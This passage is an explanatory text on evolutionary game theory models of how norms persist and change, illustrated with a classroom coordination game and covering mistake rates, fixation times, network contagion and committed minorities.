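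Bergin and Lipman proved that this holds beyond the example. Choosing suitable small mistake rates for each state can bring the process arbitrarily close to any long-run outcome that is possible without mistakes, including any division of time between two norms. Because adding mistakes rules out none of these outcomes unless the rates are restricted, they concluded that theorists need a model of why mistakes happen.

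They also identified that their objection applies only if the mistake rates under the two norms approach zero at different speeds. If mistakes are always, say, five times as common under one norm as under the other, mistake counting gives the same answer as before, since a constant factor cannot compensate for an extra power of ε.

The logit rule, under which mistakes become rarer as the payoff they forfeit grows, is a partial reply. Mistake rates then differ from state to state, as Bergin and Lipman thought they should. Under this rule, the odds of an all-R class over an all-O class in the classroom game are exp(βN(r − 1.5)), so the more likely norm switches from O to R at exactly r = 1.5. The experiments by Mäs and Nax suggest that people do make fewer mistakes when they stand to lose more payoff.

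The reply does not cover every kind of mistake. In Lim and Neary's experiment, people deviated much more often from a convention they disliked. Students might likewise keep experimenting under R at r = 1.8 because they remember that O gives higher payoffs. If they experimented ten times as often under R as under O, R's odds in the imitation model with N = 100 and β = 0.1 would fall from about 20:1 to about 2:1. Bergin and Lipman also mention work by Lawrence Blume in which the longer people have spent in a state, the less they experiment, so early accidents can decide which norm lasts.

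### Payoffs on the way to the tipping share

Mistake counting uses only the number of people who have to change. *Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1994) argues that the size of the payoff gap along the way should matter too. The people in its model are "muddlers rather than maximizers". From time to time they compare their latest payoff, which depends partly on luck, with a fixed aspiration. If the payoff falls short, they give up their behaviour and copy a random member of the population, with a small chance of error.

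In this model, a single error can start a change, and noisy learning can then carry the population to the tipping share. Binmore and Samuelson describe the population as having to "swim upstream" to get there, whereas in the mistake-counting models simultaneous mistakes take it there in a single step. The outcome therefore depends on the steepness of the payoff gap as well as its length. When errors are rare, a change also takes far less time than it would if it required dozens of simultaneous mistakes.

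Binmore and Samuelson give an example in which both norms have a tipping share of one half, so neither is risk-dominant. People who have to reconsider give up behaviour X with probability 0 if everyone plays X and 0.75 if everyone else plays Y. They give up Y with probability 0.5 if everyone plays Y and 0.25 if everyone else plays X. The better-paying norm, X, wins, and its odds grow roughly as (4/3)^N, to about 300 to 1 in a population of 20. Hardly anyone abandons X while it is common, so the first steps away from it are very difficult. X therefore still wins in a large population if the payoffs are changed slightly to make Y risk-dominant.

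*Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation* (Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues, 2006) reaches a similar conclusion for the Moran process when fitness equals payoff. The odds are then a product of payoff ratios, one for each composition of the population, instead of an exponential of payoff differences. In a large population, the behaviour with the higher average *logarithm* of payoff across all compositions prevails, which puts a behaviour whose payoff varies widely at a disadvantage.

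This moves the threshold in the classroom game. Fitness must be positive, so suppose we add 1 to every payoff. R's payoff then lies between r and r + 1, depending on what the others do, while O's lies between 1 and 3. R's payoff varies less, so R gains from the logarithm, and the threshold in a large class falls from r = 1.5 to about 1.43. If we add 10 instead, the variation is small relative to the total payoff, and the threshold is about 1.49. Adding a constant has no effect under the Fermi rule.

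The effect can be large enough to prevent a norm from prevailing even when it is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. In an example by Fudenberg and colleagues, A earns 16 against itself and 8 against B, while B earns 24 against itself and 1 against A. B is better on both counts, yet a large population spends almost all its time playing A. In Binmore and Samuelson's model, by contrast, a norm with both advantages always prevails.

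A student comparing marks out of 100 probably notices a five-mark gap in much the same way at 60 as at 70. That would mean responding to differences in payoff rather than ratios, which is closer to the Fermi rule, so the threshold of 1.5 would be a good approximation. The extreme examples need one behaviour to have a payoff many times the other's, which seems unlikely for two ways of writing a reflection.

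### Why the size of the group can change the winner

In the classroom game, class size shifts the switch only slightly, except in very small groups. With two students, the switch is at r = 1, because the only mixed state has one student of each type, and the R student earns r − 1 while the O student earns 0. Fudenberg and colleagues show that in some games a small population can favour a behaviour that is worse whatever the others do, as long as it hurts the other type more. This effect, which they call "spite", disappears in large populations.

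*Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2008) gives conditions under which a population spends nearly all its time at a single equilibrium as experiments become rare and the population grows. That equilibrium need not be the one that the replicator equation reaches from the most starting points. Fudenberg and colleagues describe three competing languages, where the replicator equation leads to the first from 35.2 per cent of starting points and to the third from 34.9 per cent. The third language still wins in a large finite population because its speakers do better than the others when they talk to people who use a different language.

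A more serious difficulty arises when students judge a behaviour by a few lucky or unlucky meetings. *Equilibrium transitions in finite populations of players* (Miękisz, 2018) reviews a model by Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo in which each person meets only one partner per period. People who reconsider adopt the behaviour that earned more on average in that period.

In an all-R class of 20 at r = 1.8, if two students take the shortcut (O) by mistake and happen to work together, each earns 2 while everybody else earns 1.8. The rest of the class may then copy them, so two mistakes are enough to move a class of any size from R to O. In the other direction, R students can earn more than O students only if they meet many of them and so lower the O average. That takes at least eight R students in a class of 20, and more in a larger class. Mistake counting therefore selects O at r = 1.8,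 although R is risk-dominant.

The result depends on whether one first takes the mistake rate to zero or the population size to infinity. Miękisz shows that if the mistake rate is low but fixed, the favoured norm can change twice as the population grows. It is the risk-dominant norm in a very small population, the higher-payoff norm in a larger one, and the risk-dominant norm again in a very large one. In a very large population, luck in the pairings averages out, so one lucky pair no longer makes its behaviour look better than everyone else's.

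## Population size and the time a change takes

The stationary distribution gives the share of time a class spends under each norm, but not the time between changes. At r = 1.8, a class of 100 with β = 0.1 spends about 95 per cent of its time under R in the long run. That figure is of little use to a lecturer whose students take shortcuts now if they all graduate before the norm first changes.

Time can be measured in rounds of N single updates, so each student reconsiders once per round on average. If students reconsider with every assignment, one round is one assignment.

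### Waiting for a change and going through it

A change of norm usually begins with a long series of failed experiments and ends with the takeover that follows a successful one. The class makes about Nμ experiments per round, and each succeeds with probability ρ, so the average wait for a successful one is

1/(Nμρ) rounds.

Most attempts to change a norm end quickly. Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, calculated how long a population following the Fermi rule takes to become uniform again after one person tries something new. If payoffs make no difference, a class of 100 needs about 10 rounds on average. The rare attempts that convert everyone average 2N(N − 1) updates, or 198 rounds.

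In a coordination game, payoffs make a successful takeover faster. Antal and Scheuring show in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* that, under the Moran process, such a takeover takes on the order of N ln N updates in a large population, compared with N(N − 1) when payoffs make no difference. The takeover time in rounds therefore grows only as the logarithm of N. In the classroom game at r = 1.5 with N = 100, the exact formula gives about 105 rounds at β = 0.1 and about 40 at β = 0.5.

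Successful changes are this fast, even though R has the lower payoff until halfway, because attempts that stay below the tipping share for long almost always fail. Most that succeed passed it quickly by luck.

Antal and Scheuring also prove that a takeover takes the same average time in both directions. Any sequence of switches that leads from one R student to an all-R class can be reversed to lead from one O student to an all-O class in the same number of updates. Reversal multiplies the probability of every such sequence by the same factor, which changes how often takeovers happen but not how long they take on average. At r = 1.8, with N = 100 and β = 0.1, a lone R student is about 20 times as likely to convert the class as a lone O student, but takeovers by O are just as quick on average. The speed at which a norm spread through a class is therefore not evidence that the incentives favoured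 it.

Raising the reward r also does little to speed up takeovers by R, though it makes them more frequent. According to Altrock and Traulsen, when imitation is weak, payoffs affect the length of a successful takeover only through how much the payoff gap changes with each new follower. In the classroom game, that change is 3/(N − 1) for every value of r.

### Why the wait grows exponentially

Until R reaches its tipping share, every step up is less likely than a step down. These disadvantages multiply, so ρ depends on the sum of R's payoff deficits along the way. The deficit is about 3 − r for the first R student and falls steadily to zero at N(1 − r/3) students. Its sum is the area of a triangle:

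½ × N(1 − r/3) × (3 − r) = N(3 − r)²/6

Apart from a factor that changes much more slowly, ρ is therefore proportional to exp(−βN(3 − r)²/6). At r = 1.5 the exponent is −0.375βN. If a class with β = 0.5 grows from 100 to 200 students, a takeover takes less than ten rounds longer, but the wait for one becomes about 100 million times as long.

The square in the exponent makes the wait very sensitive to the reward. With N = 100, β = 0.5 and μ = 0.01, the formula gives about 2 billion rounds at r = 1.5, 70,000 at r = 2 and 150 at r = 2.5. An incentive can thus shorten the wait to a practical length well before r = 3, where the old norm stops being an equilibrium.

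Antal and Scheuring find that a behaviour that earns the higher payoff whatever its share of the population has a fixed chance of taking over, however large the population, so the wait does not grow exponentially with population size. In a coexistence game, one of the two behaviours can also have a fixed chance, but the takeover takes exponentially long because the population keeps returning to its stable mixture.

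### The classroom game at r = 1.5

At r = 1.5 the two norms are almost equally hard to leave. With μ = 0.01, an all-O class waits the following number of rounds on average:

| Class size | β | ρ | Wait from 1/(Nμρ) | Wait with overlapping experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 160 | 140 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.00055 | 1,800 | 420 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.000447 | 7,500 | 2,300 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 billion | 5 million |

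At μ = 0.01, experiments are too frequent for the formula to be exact. A class of 100 produces one experiment per round, so several R students are often present at once and help one another. To account for this, the last column gives the time the full process takes until three quarters of the class play R. The correction is large but does not change the order of the four classes.

Suppose a three-year degree has ten courses a year with four assignments each, or 120 assignments in all. Only the class of 20 would change norms on a similar timescale. On average, the class of 100 would take more than three times the length of the degree with β = 0.1, and about 40,000 times its length with β = 0.5.

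The time individual classes take to change varies a lot around these averages. When the barrier between the norms is high, failed attempts have no lasting effect, so the chance of a change is about the same in every round, even after a class has taken shortcuts for three years. About 5 per cent of classes of 30 with β = 0.5 would change within 120 rounds.

A norm can persist for a long time and then give way suddenly, a pattern that Young calls punctuated equilibrium. Foot binding, for example, was a norm in China for centuries but disappeared almost entirely within a single generation.

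A group that has no norm yet can settle on one much sooner. Young describes a bargaining experiment by Gallo in which groups of six people repeatedly divided a sum with a computer-controlled seller. Eleven of the 13 groups settled on a common demand, after 33 rounds on average. These groups had no earlier norm to displace, so the result suggests how quickly a new class might form its habits but doesn't show how quickly an existing class would change them.

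### Sharp thresholds and slow changes

The product βN controls both how sharp the long-run threshold is and how long a class waits for a change of norm. In a large class, R's share of time rises from 10 to 90 per cent over a range of rewards about 4.4/(βN) wide. This range narrows to 0.1 when βN is 44. At r = 1.5, the exponential factor in ρ is then e^(−16.5), or about one in 15 million. When βN is large enough to make the threshold precise, classes therefore hardly ever switch norms by themselves.

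For this reason, the long-run result is a poor forecast for a single cohort, and the cohort's starting share is a better guide. With N = 100 and β = 0.5, a class at r = 1.6 spends 99.4 per cent of its time under R in the long run. But a cohort that starts with 20 R students is far below the tipping share of 47 per cent and will almost certainly move to O and stay there until it graduates. The long-run result is more useful for showing which direction of change is more likely when a change occurs.

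### What small size does

A small class needs fewer lucky steps to reach the tipping share, so both norms are easier to leave. For β = 0.1, μ = 0.01 and r = 1.8, the formula gives these average waits:

| Class size | From O to R | From R to O | Long-run share under R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 rounds | 220 rounds | 65% |
| 100 | 500 rounds | 10,000 rounds | 95% |

The seminar reaches the favoured norm sooner but also loses it much sooner. Good practice that appears spontaneously in a small seminar may therefore not last, and the incentives may not have caused it.

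A small class can still keep its norm, because the barrier to change depends on βN. A seminar of 20 with β = 5 has roughly the same barrier as a population of 1,000 with β = 0.1. If the seminar's members respond sharply to payoffs, an established shortcut will still be in use after they leave.

A prominent person who could steer a small group towards a new norm may be reluctant to try. Young, citing work by Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson, notes that such people gain status if the new norm benefits the group but have a lot to lose if they fail. The best-regarded student in a seminar may therefore be among the least willing to try to change its habits.

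### Fast change under moderate noise

The long waits depend on the assumption that an established norm survives everyday errors. *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* (Kreindler and Young, 2011) examines what happens when errors are more common. In its model, people revise their behaviour one at a time by the logit rule. Everyone starts with the old behaviour, but an available innovation gives a higher payoff if everyone adopts it.

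Kreindler and Young call selection fast if the expected number of revisions per person until a majority adopts the innovation stays below some limit, however large the population. Selection is fast when noise exceeds a critical level, which depends on the innovation's advantage. Below that level, the wait grows exponentially with population size. If people in a population that uses only the old behaviour choose the innovation by mistake more than about 12 per cent of the time, any advantage is enough to make selection fast. At lower error rates, the innovation needs a larger advantage. Kreindler and Young report waits of about 20 to 50 revisions per person when this initial error rate is around 5 per cent.

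Errors have this effect because they always lead some people to adopt the innovation. Their adoption makes it more attractive to others, who then adopt it and attract still more people. If there are enough errors, this feedback carries the population past the point where the old norm would otherwise have held.

In the classroom game at r = 1.8, the O norm disappears under the logit rule when β is below about 2.3. A student in an all-O class then chooses R by mistake at least 6 per cent of the time. At β = 2, this error rate is 8 per cent, and a large class goes from no R students to 90 per cent in about 13 rounds. A larger class would take no longer. At β = 5, the error rate is 0.25 per cent, and the class stays near all-O for a time that grows exponentially with class size N.

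Just above the critical noise level, change is still slow because the class passes through a bottleneck where gains in R barely exceed losses. At r = 1.8, the bottleneck is at about 18 per cent R. Kreindler and Young show that the time spent there scales as the inverse square root of the amount by which the innovation's advantage exceeds the minimum it needs. A small increase in the reward can therefore save a lot of time when a change has almost stalled.

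It is hard to tell whether students in a real class would deviate often enough for a fast change. In the two laboratory coordination games described earlier, people departed from the best reply between 4 and 8 per cent of the time, a range that includes the 6 per cent needed here. In one of the experiments, deviations also became rarer with experience, so a class might lose its chance of a fast change as it settles in.

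Kreindler and Young point out that a large population behaves the same way whether the noise comes from errors or from lasting differences in how much people like each behaviour. Some students might enjoy writing reflections enough to do so even in an all-O class. A varied intake could therefore change faster than a uniform one with the same average preferences.

Students who only copy one another need a separate source of experiments to benefit from this mechanism. If they follow the Fermi rule with β = 1.2 at r = 1.8, the O norm disappears once about 9 per cent of decisions are experiments. That share is above the deviation rates in the coordination games but well below the roughly 25 per cent of spontaneous switches in the Prisoner's Dilemma with 400 students.

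### A general test for fast convergence

*Fast convergence in evolutionary models* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2016) gives conditions that also apply to other learning rules. The population must reach a set of states quickly, meaning that the expected time from any starting point stays bounded as N grows. It must also leave that set slowly, meaning that the chance of moving a noticeable distance away within any fixed time goes to zero as N grows.

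Their test for reaching the set uses a Lyapunov function, V, which measures how far the population still has to go. V can never be negative. Suppose that whenever the population is outside the target set, a single update lowers V by at least c/N on average. In one round V then falls by at least about c, so the expected time to reach the target is at most

V(start)/c rounds.

For the classroom game, V can be the share of students who do not play R. The condition then holds if a student who reconsiders chooses R with a probability at least c above R's current share. At r = 1.8 and β = 2, this is true with c = 0.031 for every share up to one half, so a class that starts with no R students reaches an R majority within about 32 rounds on average, whatever its size. A large class actually takes about nine rounds. The bound is higher because it assumes that R spreads at its slowest rate throughout.

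For the population to leave the target set slowly, two further conditions must hold. V must tend to fall just outside the set, so that the population drifts back in, and only a limited number of people may switch in one update. An escape then takes many steps against the drift, and the time until one occurs grows at least exponentially with N, whether the class's norm is good or bad.

Ellison and colleagues show that with three or more behaviours, too much noise prevents a majority from forming, because each behaviour ends up with a roughly equal share. If the behaviours also have nearly equal payoffs, no level of noise quickly produces a majority for the best one.

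Limited information can spread a norm without the help of errors. Suppose each student who reconsiders asks two random classmates what they do and chooses the best reply to that sample. At r = 1.8, a single R student among the two makes R the better choice, because one half is above the 40 per cent tipping share. The chance of choosing R is then 1 − (1 − x)², which exceeds x for any share between 0 and 1, so R grows from a few students without any tipping point. This is an example of a result by Sandholm that Kreindler and Young describe. But it depends on the sample size. A student who asks three classmates needs two of them to play R, and the tipping share rises to 50 per cent.

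Change can also be fast in a large population when students respond mainly to a few friends in a network. Some upper limits on the waiting time hold for any network structure. *Rapid innovation diffusion in social networks* derives one that applies when the innovation's advantage is large enough and choices are noisy enough. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues give another in *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*.

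### Students who leave and arrive

All the calculations so far assume that the same students stay throughout the change. In a real degree programme, new students replace part of the population each year. If they adopt the existing norm, it can persist after everyone who started it has left. If they bring their own habits, the effect is like many students experimenting at once, which would almost never happen if each experimented independently.

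Suppose that everyone takes shortcuts in a three-year programme with 50 students in each year and r = 1.8, and that a new introductory course then persuades every newcomer to do the work. After the first intake, R's share is 33 per cent, which is below the tipping share of 40 per cent, so it starts to decline. The second intake again replaces a third of the students. If the remaining R students are spread evenly over the year groups, R then passes 40 per cent as long as more than 10 per cent of the programme still played R just before this intake.

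Whether R lasts that long depends on how strongly students respond to payoffs. By the replicator approximation, its share falls from 33 to 10 per cent in about six rounds at β = 1 and about 60 at β = 0.1. With 40 assignments a year and β = 1, the first group of newcomers would conform to the shortcut norm before the second group arrived, and the second group would find almost no one still doing the work. At β = 0.1, enough of the first group would still be doing the work for the second group to tip the programme. A department could also avoid the problem by supporting the first group until the next one arrives.

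Sandholm and Pauzner (1997), in *Evolution, Population Growth, and History Dependence*, added growth to the mistake-counting model of Mailath and colleagues. In a population of fixed size, enough people will eventually make the same mistake at once to overturn any norm. As a population grows, as in an expanding programme, the number of mistakes required keeps rising, so norms are overturned this way more rarely.

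Sandholm and Pauzner find that even logarithmic population growth can be enough to make a norm permanent. In a rough calculation, if the mistake rate is ε and a share y of a population of size N must err to overturn a norm, the chance of this in one period is about ε^(yN). When N grows as K ln t, where t is the number of periods so far, that chance becomes t^(−s), with s = Ky ln(1/ε). The sum of these chances over all future periods is finite only if s is above 1, in which case the norm eventually stops changing.

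The risk-dominant norm has the larger y, so in a narrow range of growth rates only that norm can become permanent, and the population always ends up with it. With faster growth, either norm can become permanent. As mistakes become rarer, the chance that the population keeps the norm it first moved towards approaches one.

Over a limited period, for a given mistake rate, the population size that virtually guarantees dependence on history grows only with the logarithm of the period's length. Sandholm and Pauzner conclude that we should expect history to matter unless the period is more than exponentially long relative to the population size.

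The pilot year of a new course is therefore important. At r = 1.8, a pilot group of 15 needs only six R students to reach the tipping share, whereas a course of 200 needs 80. If later students join gradually and adopt the behaviour they find, the habits of the first 15 can become the norm for all 200.

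## Friend groups, networks and committed minorities

The waiting times in the previous section assume a well-mixed population, in which every student is equally likely to meet and copy every other. Real students mostly work with a few friends. If one of a student's two friends starts doing the assignment properly, half of the student's contacts play R, even if almost no one else in the class does.

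### How a norm spreads around a ring

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, studied large populations in which players meet only a small set of neighbours. Each player chooses the best reply to what those neighbours did last and occasionally makes a mistake. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, sets out the model for players on a ring.

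Suppose 100 students sit in a circle and each works only with the two students beside them. The reward is r = 1.8 and everyone plays O.

1. **A pair appears.** Two adjacent students play R by mistake. Each now has one R neighbour and one O neighbour, so R earns 1.3 and O earns 1. Both stay with R.
2. **The edges switch.** The O student next to the pair also has one R neighbour and one O neighbour, and so switches to R.
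3. **The cluster grows.** The next student along now faces the same choice. If everyone reconsiders in every round, the cluster gains one student at each end per round and fills the ring after 49 rounds.

In a well-mixed class of 100, about 40 students would have to make the mistake in the same round. If each student errs once in 100 decisions, the chance of this in any round is below one in 10⁵⁰. On the ring, two neighbours make the mistake together about once in 100 rounds. A larger ring has more places where such a pair can appear, so the wait for one does not grow with N.

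The same argument works when students have k neighbours on each side. A cluster of k adjacent R students can start the spread, and a cluster of k + 1 can also sustain itself. Overturning the R norm takes at least one mistake for every k + 1 students, or 50 mistakes on the ring of 100 with one neighbour on each side. Ellison concludes that history largely determines play in large well-mixed populations, but evolutionary forces may determine it when people interact with only a few neighbours.

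Local interaction also weakens Bergin and Lipman's objection about unequal mistake rates. In their example, O prevails in a well-mixed class once α, the exponent that makes mistakes rarer under O, is above 1.5. On the ring of 100, α would have to be about 50 for O to prevail, because a single mistake can start the spread of R.

The argument holds only if R is risk-dominant and students choose best replies. Suppose instead students copy the highest earner among themselves and their two neighbours. At r = 1.8, the O student at the edge of a long R cluster sees an R neighbour earning 1.3 and an O neighbour earning 2, and stays with O. The R student at the edge sees an R neighbour earning 1.8 and an O neighbour earning 1, and stays with R. R spreads only if r is above 2.5, and O spreads only if r is below 1.

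The result may also differ if students can choose their partners. Weidenholzer reviews models in which players leave places where the risk-dominant norm prevails and gather where the payoff-dominant one does. At r = 1.8, such movement would favour O.

*Coordination and local interaction* (Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus, 1998) reports an experiment that fits the ring model. Participants repeatedly played a three-person coordination game. Those in fixed groups quickly settled on the payoff-dominant norm, while those who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. In a follow-up, *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, the number of neighbours on the circle had no long-run effect on participants' choices.

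### Morris's contagion threshold

Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, asks when a behaviour can spread by best replies from a finite group to an infinite population with any pattern of contacts. For each pattern there is a *contagion threshold*, the highest tipping share at which this is possible. Since the tipping share in the classroom game is 1 − r/3, a contagion threshold of ξ means that R needs a reward of at least 3(1 − ξ):

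| Pattern of contacts | Contagion threshold | Reward R needs |
|---|---|---|
| Line, two neighbours each | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Square grid, four neighbours each | 1/4 | 2.25 |
| Square grid with diagonals, eight neighbours each | 3/8 | 1.875 |
| Groups of five in a row, plus one contact in each adjacent group | 1/6 | 2.5 |

The contagion threshold is never above one half, so only a risk-dominant norm can spread in this way. If everyone needs more than half of their contacts to adopt the behaviour before they do, each new adopter removes more links between adopters and non-adopters than they add. The number of these links therefore falls with each adoption, and the spread must stop.

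Tight groups can block a norm because their members interact mostly with one another. Morris measures a group's *cohesion* by the smallest share of contacts that any member has inside the group. At r = 1.8, a student switches to R only if at least 40 per cent of their contacts play it, so an O group with a cohesion above 60 per cent keeps playing O even if everyone else plays R. In the groups of five, each student has four contacts inside the group and two outside, so the cohesion is 67 per cent.

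The same cohesion protects an R group surrounded by O students, since only 40 per cent of its members' contacts need to be within the group. Any arrangement in which the members of each group agree is therefore stable at r = 1.8. A ring of 20 such groups has more than a million stable arrangements, whereas a well-mixed class has only two stable states. A lecturer who finds both norms in one course may be seeing a lasting pattern rather than a change in progress.

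Overlap among friends can block a norm, but it may also help one spread. Morris shows that the contagion threshold is close to one half when the number of people within n steps of a student grows slowly with n and contacts follow a sufficiently regular pattern. Friends of friends are then often friends already, so a student at the edge of a cluster is likely to know several people in it. Morris cites a study of junior high school students in which the network of best and second-best friends expanded much more slowly with each step than the network of seventh and eighth-best friends. A norm that needs support from several people may therefore spread better through close friendships, provided those friendships do not form closed groups.

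These thresholds apply when a norm spreads from a single finite cluster and no one makes mistakes. The required reward can be lower if the first adopters are scattered. On the square grid, a result by In Ho Lee and Ákos Valentinyi suggests that a risk-dominant norm always spreads if a small random share of a very large population starts with it, which would lower the required reward from 2.25 to 1.5. Morris also describes work by Young showing that change can be fast without contagion between groups if everyone belongs to a small close-knit group, because each group can change through its own members' mistakes.

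### How many friends, and which copying rule

Students who copy, and do not calculate best replies, need a different analysis. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Martin Nowak derived a replicator equation for large networks in which everyone has the same number of contacts, k. Cassese (2018), in *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, presents it for three updating rules:

- **Birth–death:** a student, more likely a successful one, passes their behaviour to a random friend.
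- **Death–birth:** a random student drops their behaviour and copies a friend, more likely a successful one.
- **Imitation:** as in death–birth, but the student may also keep their own behaviour, with a chance that depends on how well it does.

The network has the same effect as a change in the payoffs from mismatches. It adds a correction h to what A earns against B and subtracts h from what B earns against A. Under death–birth updating, for example,

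h = [(k + 1)a + b − c − (k + 1)d] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)]

In the classroom game, the tipping share becomes 1 − (r + h)/3. It is below one half, so that R needs the smaller share to spread, when:

- birth–death: a + b > c + d, or r > 1.5
- death–birth: (k + 1)a + (k − 1)b > (k − 1)c + (k + 1)d, or r > 1.5 + 1/(2k)
- imitation: (k + 3)a + (k + 1)b > (k + 1)c + (k + 3)d, or r > 1.5 + 1/(2k + 4)

The second and third conditions give more weight to a and d, the payoffs from meeting one's own type, because copying between friends produces clusters of students who behave alike. This helps the payoff-dominant norm, which is O when r is below 2.

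To put in numbers, compare a student with four friends and one with 36 contacts, the average in a French high school according to Su, McAvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary Dynamics with Game Transitions*:

| Rule | Contacts | R has the smaller tipping share above | Tipping share at r = 1.8 | O norm unstable above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth–death | 4 | r = 1.5 | 30% | r = 2.25 |
| Death–birth | 4 | r = 1.625 | 41% | r = 2.56 |
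| Imitation | 4 | r = 1.583 | 38% | r = 2.46 |
| Birth–death | 36 | r = 1.5 | 39% | r = 2.92 |
| Death–birth | 36 | r = 1.514 | 40% | r = 2.97 |
| Imitation | 36 | r = 1.513 | 40% | r = 2.97 |
| Well-mixed | everyone | r = 1.5 | 40% | r = 3 |

When each student has 36 contacts, the class behaves almost like a well-mixed one. With four contacts each, the reward at which R gains the advantage rises by at most 0.125, but the O norm becomes unstable at a much lower reward. Having few friends therefore reduces hysteresis. Under birth–death updating with four friends, both norms are stable only between r = 0.75 and r = 2.25, a range half as wide as in a well-mixed class.

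The number of contacts matters far more in a dilemma, where people benefit others at a cost to themselves. Su and colleagues cite the rule that, under death–birth updating, natural selection favours cooperation only if the benefit divided by the cost exceeds k, the number of contacts. With 36 contacts, the benefit must be more than 36 times the cost. In the classroom game, the corresponding change in r is about one per cent.

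These formulas assume that payoffs influence copying only weakly and that a student's friends rarely know one another. The second assumption is doubtful, because students' friends often know one another. It is also unclear how many contacts to count, because a student may meet 36 people but care about the opinion of only four.

### Norms on small-world and scale-free networks

Simulations can include people whose friends know one another. In *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (October 2026), Lorenzetti, Szekely and colleagues simulated a new norm competing with an established one. People gain only if they follow the same norm, and they gain more if it is the new one, by an amount that depends on its "convenience". At each step, one random person reconsiders. With probability q, called "conformism", that person copies a random neighbour regardless of payoff. Otherwise the person follows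 the Fermi rule.

The simulations used two kinds of network. A *small-world* network starts as a ring on which each person has ten neighbours. A small share of the links, usually 5 per cent, is then redirected to random people, which creates shortcuts. In a *scale-free* network, a few people have very many links and most have few. At the start, 10 per cent of the population followed the new norm, and the simulation ran 100 times for each combination of settings.

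On the small-world networks, a clear boundary separated settings where the old norm survived from those where the new one took over. High convenience and low conformism favoured the new norm. The boundary became sharper as the population grew from 500 to 1,500, just as the long-run threshold becomes sharper in a larger well-mixed class.

The success of a 10 per cent cluster is further evidence that local interaction matters. Mismatches have a payoff of zero in this game, so the tipping share in a well-mixed population would be below 10 per cent only if the new norm's payoff were more than nine times the old one's. Lorenzetti and colleagues considered much smaller advantages. The cluster could still tip the population, probably because people at the cluster's edge had several neighbours inside it, as on Ellison's ring.

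They found no comparable boundary on scale-free networks. In their explanation, the outcome depends on whether the first adopters include a highly connected person, which is unlikely if adopters are chosen at random. However, they describe the first adopters as a compact cluster in one part of the paper and as randomly placed in another, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the network itself.

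Conformism slowed the spread of a new norm before the tipping point and sped it up afterwards. In less conformist populations, the norm reached a critical mass sooner, but people kept changing their minds and full agreement took longer.

When the norm's advantage was large, more shortcuts made it spread faster, as they would for a rumour that a person needs to hear only once. When the advantage was small, the first few shortcuts sped up the spread, but adding more slowed it down. A shortcut takes the norm to a distant part of the network, but a person there may have only one contact who follows it. Lorenzetti and colleagues compare this with *complex contagion*, in which people need reinforcement from several others before they adopt a behaviour. Their rules don't require such reinforcement, so the pattern comes from the payoffs and the network. A teacher promoting a norm with a modest advantage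 could therefore do worse by spreading the first R students across the course than by keeping them together.

### How a committed minority shifts the tipping point

So far every student has been willing to switch. A *committed minority* is a group that keeps to one behaviour regardless of payoff. Suppose r = 1.8 and m students in a well-mixed class of 100 always play R.

If the other students choose best replies, 40 − m of them must switch, because R has the higher payoff once 40 students play it and the m committed students already do. When m reaches 40, R is the best reply even if all the others play O, so the O norm is no longer stable. In a large class of N students, x*N − m others must switch, and the O norm disappears when m reaches x*N.

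Under the Fermi rule, a smaller minority is enough, because other students sometimes copy a committed classmate but the committed never copy them back. Let j be the total number of R students and Dⱼ the payoff advantage of R. An O student looks at an R student at a rate proportional to j(N − j). Only j − m of the R students can switch, so they look at O students at a rate proportional to (j − m)(N − j). An O student who looks is exp(βDⱼ) times as likely to switch as an R student who looks. R therefore tends to grow when j exp(βDⱼ) is greater than j − m, or

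m > j(1 − exp(βDⱼ))

As j rises from zero, the right-hand side rises to a peak and falls back to zero near 40, where the payoffs are equal. If m is below the peak, the two sides are equal at two values of j. The lower one is a stable state in which most students play O but a few copy the committed. The upper one is the new tipping point. As m increases, the two values move together, and when m passes the peak both disappear. R then tends to grow from any starting point. For β = 1:

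| Committed students | Others who play R while the O norm lasts | Others needed to tip the class | Others needed under best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | about 3 | 30 | 35 |
| 8 | about 7 | 22 | 32 |
| 10 | O norm unstable | 0 | 30 |

Each of the first five committed students thus reduces the number of others needed by two on average. The minority required to remove the O norm rises with β, from 2 students at β = 0.1 to 10 at β = 1, 24 at β = 5 and 30 at β = 10, and it approaches 40 as β grows further.

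Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, found the same dependence in a stag hunt, where the critical number of committed cooperators per ordinary player fell from about 0.4 at β = 10 to about 0.08 at β = 1. *The impact of variable commitment in the Naming Game on consensus formation* reports that the stable state and the tipping point also merge in the naming game, a model of how people agree on a word. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports that experiments typically find a critical minority of 20 to 30 per cent. In the classroom example, that range would correspond to a β between roughly 3.5 and 11, though the experiments used other games.

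If nobody is committed to O and nobody experiments, even one student committed to R prevents the class from staying all-O, so it must eventually become all-R. Nakajima and Masuda (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots*, therefore studied how long this takes under the Moran process when the committed share stays fixed as the population size N grows. The number of rounds grows only as ln N above the critical share, but exponentially with N below it.

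Even when there are fewer committed students than the critical number, they act as a permanent source of experiments because classmates can always copy them. In a class of 100 where everyone else plays O, with β = 0.1, classmates copy a single committed R student about as often as they would try R at an experimentation rate of 0.005. Sandholm uses one committed person for each behaviour so that neither can go extinct.

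Committed people do not help in every game. Cardillo and Masuda found that in a coexistence game with high β, adding committed cooperators reduced cooperation among everyone else, because defectors benefited from the committed cooperators. If the shortcut is copying classmates' drafts, students who always write a draft could similarly make copying more attractive.

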